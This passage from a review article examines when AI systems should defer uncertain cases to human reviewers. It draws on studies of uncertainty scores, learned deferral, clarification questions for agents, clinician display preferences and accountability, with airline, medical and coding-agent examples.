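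AUROC didn't reliably predict how many errors reviewers would find on a fixed budget either. In four of the nine combinations, the score with the higher AUROC led reviewers to fewer errors when they could check 20% of the pixels. Reviewing larger regions instead of single pixels reversed the ranking of methods in 63% of the settings tested. On images of polyps, one dropout score caught 46% of the errors when the system deferred fixed squares and 80% when it deferred the highest-scoring patches. The best score for the airline may similarly depend on whether it sends its agents single messages or a customer's whole correspondence.

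### Uncertainty scores and learned deferral

A system can also learn from past errors when to defer to a human. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two such methods with five uncertainty scores on about 101,000 eye photographs, 3% of which showed glaucoma. It measures accuracy on the images the system did not defer, weighting healthy and diseased eyes equally.

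As the system deferred more images, accuracy on the rest increased for three of the scores: those from a single network's probability, Flipout and SWAG, which samples network weights from a bell curve fitted to the values they took during training. With dropout, accuracy fell steadily, so the system was deferring images that it would have classified correctly.

The two learned methods helped at first, but one began to do worse after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not the model could classify them. When the researchers added visual noise to the images, only SWAG and Flipout still worked as intended.

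Learned deferral was also hard to fit to a fixed budget. The share of images deferred depended on a penalty set before training, and small changes to the penalty changed that share a lot. An airline using such a method might have to retrain it repeatedly to get close to 500 messages a day, whereas it can cut off a ranked list at any length.

However, neither learned method had data on which images a human expert gets right, so the study didn't test the main advantage of learning to defer. Learning can also work better when added to a finished model. Maganti and Gowda trained a small error predictor with uncertainty among its inputs, and it found more errors than the plain uncertainty score in 16 of 18 comparisons at a 20% budget. In one comparison, the share of errors found rose from 58% to 87%. But a predictor trained on one data set and used on another did significantly worse than a retrained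 one in half of the comparisons. Both studies suggest that learned rules are least reliable on unfamiliar data, such as messages about a new fare.

### Asking the model for the reason

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check online content against a policy. The model can answer "yes" or "no", or it can report why it can't decide by answering "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Bachar and colleagues classify missing evidence, such as an unclear video frame, as aleatoric uncertainty and cases the policy doesn't cover as epistemic uncertainty.

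Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and addressing gaps in the policy by changing the policy or retraining. Under their labels, a rule to review only epistemic cases would keep the missing-evidence cases from the senior reviewers. They did not test whether the model identifies the right reason or whether the proposed recipients can settle the cases.

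A small model combined the flags with the language model's probabilities and stated confidence to estimate the chance that each answer was wrong. Leaving out the flags made escalation more expensive, most visibly for two small Gemini models. For most models, though, the probabilities contributed more than the flags. The flags could have only a limited effect because the model used them in fewer than 5% of cases.

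The test of GPT-4o mini on text posts had about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The published scores imply that the combined predictor caught 105 of the errors with 148 escalations. The best single score, the gap between the two highest probabilities, caught 117 but needed 331 escalations. The combined predictor therefore caught about twice as many errors per escalation, although the two were not compared at the same review budget.

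Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $132 with the single score, $38 with the combined predictor and $127 with no escalation. These figures exaggerate the saving because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. In their set-up, a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so a caught error should cost 0.64, but the formula also subtracts the avoided error, giving −0.36. If each error counts only once, never escalating costs 150, the combined predictor about 140 and the single score about 245. A cutoff chosen with the corrected formula would probably escalate fewer cases and save somewhat more.

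### Who corrects the escalated cases

None of the deferral comparisons above had people review the chosen cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) at least simulates a reviewer who makes mistakes at a set rate.

| Study | What happens to an escalated case |
|---|---|
| Lail, ChaosNLI | Labels that people supplied years earlier improve an estimate of how annotators divide |
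| Toure and Stephens | It drops out of the score |
| Wundram and Baumgartner | It drops out of the score |
| Maganti | It drops out of the score |
| Maganti and Gowda | It counts as corrected, with simulated imperfect reviewers in an additional check |
| Bachar and colleagues | It counts as corrected |
| Yu and colleagues | A perfect reviewer corrects it in the main results, and a simulated fallible one decides it in a further test |

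Leaving escalated cases out of the score has much the same effect as assuming a perfect reviewer, because the system gets full credit for escalating a case that nobody could resolve, such as the standby question. This removes the main reason to prefer epistemic uncertainty. If the reviewer is perfect and all errors are equally serious, the best ranking is by the chance of error, whatever its cause. When mutual information beats entropy in such a test, it does so by finding serious errors better. The test can't measure how many reviews mutual information saves by avoiding noisy cases.

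Yu and colleagues' system predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. A missed warm day counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. A learned risk score that combined several uncertainty signals ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But with perfect reviewers, the learned score gave a loss of 0.567 a day, while Chow's rule based on confidence alone gave 0.416. Issuing warnings at a lower probability, without any human review, gave 0.596, so most of the learned score's reduction in loss was available without reviewers. At fixed review rates, which of three scores gave the lowest loss depended on the rate.

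The learned score sent 44% of days to review, and the model was already right on 93% of them. A reviewer has to be right more often than that to raise accuracy. In the simulation, accuracy was 92.7% without review. It fell to 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every day, but real ones will probably struggle on some of the same days as the model. Someone who is right 95% of the time overall could fall below 93% on the days sent for review.

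## What to ask, and whom, once a case is escalated

Tests of deferral usually end when the system hands over a case. In practice, the system also has to choose who reviews it and what to ask them, and a poor choice can waste even a well-timed review.

Lin and colleagues pair each source of uncertainty in AI agents with a response. An unclear instruction calls for a question to the user. A missing fact calls for a search of documents or databases, or for handing the case to someone else. An unreliable tool calls for a repeated query or a second source. These responses aren't interchangeable, because a search can't resolve an instruction that leaves the user's intention open, and asking users for facts they may not know can waste their time.

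### One software request

Suppose a manager at the airline tells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to "delete the old customer records". Four things are unclear:

- how long ago a customer must have last flown for the record to count as old
- whether the law requires the airline to keep the invoices stored with the records
- whether another program still uses the records
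- whether any of these customers will come back and want their history.

Only the manager can say what they meant by "old." A five-year cutoff in the airline's documents would make that reading more likely, but wouldn't confirm that the manager meant it. The agent should ask the manager and offer the readings that would lead to different deletions, such as older than two years or older than five.

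If an instruction leaves several details open, the agent has to choose which to ask about. Lin and colleagues describe a rule by Deng and colleagues (2026), which selects the question q whose answer should reveal the most about the user's intention:

q* = the question with the largest I(θ; A_q)

Here θ is the intention, A_q is the user's answer to question q, and I is the mutual information between them. The agent asks only if this expected gain exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user.

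The agent should ask the manager which cutoff to use before asking which file format the list of deleted records should be in, because it can convert a file in seconds but can't restore a deleted record. A rule that only counted bits would put the format first, since eight equally likely formats amount to three bits of uncertainty and two equally likely cutoffs amount to one. Lin and colleagues describe the best question as the one that most reduces uncertainty relevant to the decision.

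With the invoices, however, the manager may not know the law, and a wrong guess could give the agent permission to break it. The agent should look up the airline's retention policy and, if that doesn't settle the question, ask the legal department. It should also record how reliable the answer was. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent can store an uncertain guess in its memory and later retrieve it as a fact.

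Perhaps nobody knows whether another program still uses the records, but the agent can test this by deleting them from a copy of the database and checking whether the airline's other software still works. This test might miss a program that runs once a month, so the agent could also hide the real records for a month and see whether anything fails.

Waiting helps only while the agent can still change course. Lin and colleagues compare the decision to an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may bring evidence about whether the agent needs help but also risks an irreversible step. If there is a 20% chance the agent has chosen the wrong records, asking the manager is very useful before the deletion and nearly useless afterwards.

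Finally, no document, expert or test can reveal which customers will return. The agent should follow a stated policy, for example that the airline deletes records after five years and accepts that some returning customers will have to enter their details again. If there is no policy, someone with the authority to set one has to decide how much inconvenience is acceptable, which doesn't require predicting who will come back.

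### Choosing between asking and searching

An agent can't reliably choose among these actions from a single confidence score. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step. *Action confidence* is how sure the agent is that its next action will help complete the task. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, for a fully specified request, to 1, for one that lacks critical details. If request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the system asks the user, whatever the action confidence. A shopping agent that finds many similar shirts may have low action confidence, but it needs to ask the customer only if a detail such as the size is missing.

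Matsnev tested this in two simulated settings, an online shop and a set of household tasks. He made half of the tasks underspecified and measured F1, which here falls when the agent fails to ask about an underspecified task or asks about a fully specified one. Averaged over five language models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a method that also kept earlier confidence scores in the agent's history.

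The method identifies unclear requests but doesn't distinguish missing facts from noise, since both can lower action confidence. Real requests may be incomplete less than half the time, in which case the same threshold would produce a larger share of unnecessary questions.

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) gave models a wider choice of searching for documents, questioning the user or reasoning further. The models, especially the weaker ones, tended to mistake insufficient documents for an ambiguous query, so they questioned the user instead of searching again. Models that rarely ask for clarification when simply answering a question may therefore ask too often when a prompt offers the option. In the software example, such an agent would ask the manager about tax law instead of looking it up.

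### What reviewers want to see

The system also has to decide what to show the person who receives the case. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines. The survey described an AI agent that escalates a prescription because its confidence is low, and gave two possible reasons for the low confidence without using the technical terms. In the aleatoric scenario, several drugs are defensible and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. In the epistemic scenario, the agent's training data contain few patients like this one.

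Of those who answered, 59.8% said the two situations require a fundamentally different approach to the review, and another 9.8% saw minor differences. About 23% would approach both in the same way. The clinicians also chose what the screen should show:

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs (aleatoric) | Unfamiliar kind of patient (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
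| Patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues had predicted this shift. A list of options saves the clinician work when several treatments are defensible. But when the patient is unlike those in the training data, the agent has no tested basis for any recommendation, and a clinician may follow a wrong one because it came from a computer. Still, fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the recommendation withheld when the uncertainty was epistemic, and some wrote that they wanted both displays.

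These are stated preferences, not measured outcomes. Most respondents worked in a single hospital system, and none treated a patient with either display. Whether the uncertainty in the aleatoric scenario is really aleatoric also depends on who is asked, as is often true of such labels. A new clinical trial might show which drug is better, but no reviewer could run one before writing the prescription.

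### What people do with the information

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, measured behaviour instead. In two online experiments, participants estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI adviser and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a participant moved towards the middle of the AI's range, as a share of its distance from their first estimate. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of 0.5.

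The first experiment had 80 participants, who each priced 12 houses. Half learned that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Reliance fell as the ranges widened, but the stated kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster under knowledge uncertainty, but that could easily have been chance (p = 0.08).

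In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 homes each. One group saw only the range. The other also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, not a significant difference. In the second group, reliance fell as either rating rose, and the two kinds of uncertainty had similar effects at every level. When both were very high, the median weight was zero, so at least half of the estimates didn't move towards the advice.

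In an exploratory analysis, people who saw separate ratings for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rejected the advice more often when a rating was high. The effect was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026 after correction) and borderline for epistemic (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether relying less on the advice was appropriate, so the extra rejections may have made the estimates better or worse.

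The participants had taken a tutorial on the two kinds of uncertainty and passed a test on it, yet they mostly responded to the amount of uncertainty rather than its source. They were members of the public who were pricing houses, and clinicians might respond differently. Still, an airline shouldn't expect much from a screen that reads "high epistemic uncertainty". "New fare: check the rule book" would at least give the agent something to do, though neither experiment tested instructions like this.

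### When the model withholds its answer

Simulations of deferral commonly assume that people told that a model has abstained will decide as they would have without the model. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient could have any combination of the three.

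Each clinician assessed three patients alone and six with an AI model's predictions. For one group, the screen showed every prediction. For the other, the researchers replaced the predictions they knew to be mostly wrong with the message "the model defers to you". The table compares how clinicians did on the diagnoses for which the model was unreliable.

| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Conditions missed | Absent conditions diagnosed |
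|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| The model's mostly wrong predictions | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| "The model defers to you" | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining two-point gap was not statistically significant. But the pattern of errors changed. Clinicians who saw the message missed 18% more of the conditions that were present than clinicians working alone, and failed to treat 35% more of them, though only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

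Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed a check that they understood it. The predictions still shown for the other conditions may have drawn their attention. The clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder, and may have switched to slower reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

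The researchers ran the test in an online survey and used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no deployed system could do. Even so, the result complicates the preference for seeing no recommendation that many of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents expressed. Withholding an answer protects reviewers from a bad suggestion but can still influence them. A hospital should therefore count missed treatments separately before it adopts such a display, because overall accuracy could hide a change in them.

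### Cases that the system labels as noise

The expected-loss calculation implies that a case should never reach a reviewer if nobody can reduce its uncertainty. For the standby message, the gain from review was −0.05, which is the loss from asking. This conclusion assumes that the system has classified the uncertainty correctly, that its estimates of how bad each outcome would be are accurate, and that it doesn't matter who decides.

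Classification is the easiest of these to check. Suppose the system marks 500 messages a day as noise, but some are really fare questions, and reviewing a fare question lowers the expected loss by 0.35. If each review costs 0.05, reading all 500 is worthwhile only if more than one in seven is a fare question. If the true share is one in twenty, full review costs 25 units a day and prevents fewer than nine errors. Reading a random sample of 20 a day costs one unit, and ten days of sampling should turn up about ten misclassified messages, enough to show the airline that its "noise" label needs work.

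### Disagreement that discussion can settle

Likely disagreement among experts can be a reason to involve another person. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to find eye photographs that doctors would grade differently for diabetic retinopathy. They proposed that a hospital could use such a model to identify patients who might need a second opinion, but they tested only the predictions, not this use of them. For more than 20% of the images in their main data set, doctors' grades differed on whether the patient needed a specialist. The most serious mistake is failing to refer someone who needs treatment, because that patient may go blind.

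The usual method is to train a classifier to predict the grades and then measure the spread of its prediction. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict disagreement between doctors directly. The two methods can give different results because the doctors had seen patient histories, while the model saw only the photographs. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3. A classifier predicts an even split for both, which looks like maximum disagreement. A model trained on disagreement predicts that doctors will agree about each patient, so neither needs a second opinion. Both still need a first opinion from someone who can read the history, so this score can't be used to decide whether to involve a doctor at all.

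In the main test, the direct method identified high-disagreement images with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 for the classifiers. A separate test used images that many doctors, mostly specialists, had graded individually. Three doctors had also discussed each image and agreed on one grade. The direct models ranked these images by how far individual grades would fall from the agreed one, and their ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades.

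The discussions also show that disagreement isn't always noise. One photograph had received a wide spread of grades, but after discussing it, the doctors agreed that it showed no disease. A system that treated the original spread as irreducible would have stopped before the discussion that resolved it. However, agreement doesn't prove that the final grade was right, and Raghu and colleagues did not test whether second opinions improved patients' health.

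### Stakes, values and consent

Even when the probabilities are right and nobody can improve them, a person may know better than the system what is at stake. Suppose a hotel room costs the airline €120 and a standby passenger has a 50% chance of being stranded. For a passenger who lives an hour away, the airline might put the harm of a night without a room at €150. The expected harm is then €75, so it shouldn't book the room. For a parent travelling with a baby, it might put the harm at €600. The expected harm is then €300, so it should book the room. A system that treats the two passengers alike will get one of these decisions wrong, however accurate its 50% is.

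High stakes justify a review only if the reviewer can make an error less likely or judge its consequences better. If an error costs €10,000, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves €100 on average, so even a small improvement can justify a review.

Some choices depend on what the affected person wants. When several drugs are equally defensible, the decision may depend on whether the patient would prefer a weekly injection or a daily pill that causes drowsiness. This uncertainty can be reduced by asking the patient rather than the clinician, although the answer does not make any medical outcome more predictable.

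Consent is a separate reason to ask the patient. If a system could predict with 95% accuracy which treatment a patient would accept, it would still not have the patient's permission. Some of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents worried that autonomous prescribing would weaken shared decision-making between patients and clinicians.

### Who answers for the outcome

A person may also need to decide so that somebody is accountable. LaRocco and colleagues described four cases in which an AI agent's prescription led to a serious reaction, and asked clinicians to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. In all four, the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) received higher average ratings than the individuals. The patient was rated lowest every time, even though the clinicians were told that the patient had agreed to the use of the agent. These clinicians did not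 think that consent to the technology shifted responsibility for its errors to the patient.

When the agent escalated the case and the clinician agreed with it, respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible, by 0.16 points, if the agent had reported low confidence rather than high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues also argue that responsibility for the outcome falls more naturally on the clinician who made the choice when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and on the developer when it is epistemic. Their survey doesn't test this, because the four cases varied the agent's confidence but not the reason for it.

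Accountability can also be a poor reason for review if the reviewer has no real control. One respondent would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any blame for its mistakes. An airline agent with ten seconds to approve each standby decision and no power to book a hotel room would take on responsibility without being able to change anything.

### Justifying review without a gain in accuracy

None of these reasons implies that a human reviewer will predict outcomes better than the model. Physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, according to Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article. If a hospital or an airline sends cases with irreducible uncertainty to people, it should justify this by the stakes or by who has the authority to decide, not by an expected fall in errors.

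Standby reviews are better judged by whether the right person made the decision, understood the consequences, and had enough time and power to choose differently. Counting corrected errors would make every such review look like a waste, and might tempt reviewers to overrule the model just to show that they had contributed. These reviews also need their own share of the budget, because they would always come last in a queue ranked by expected gain in accuracy.

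A supervisor can settle many of these cases with one rule, as with refunds after a train strike. For example, the airline could hold a room for any standby passenger who is travelling with a small child or has more than a 50% chance of being stranded far from home. The system then needs to escalate only the messages that the rule doesn't cover, such as one from a passenger who needs refrigerated medicine overnight.
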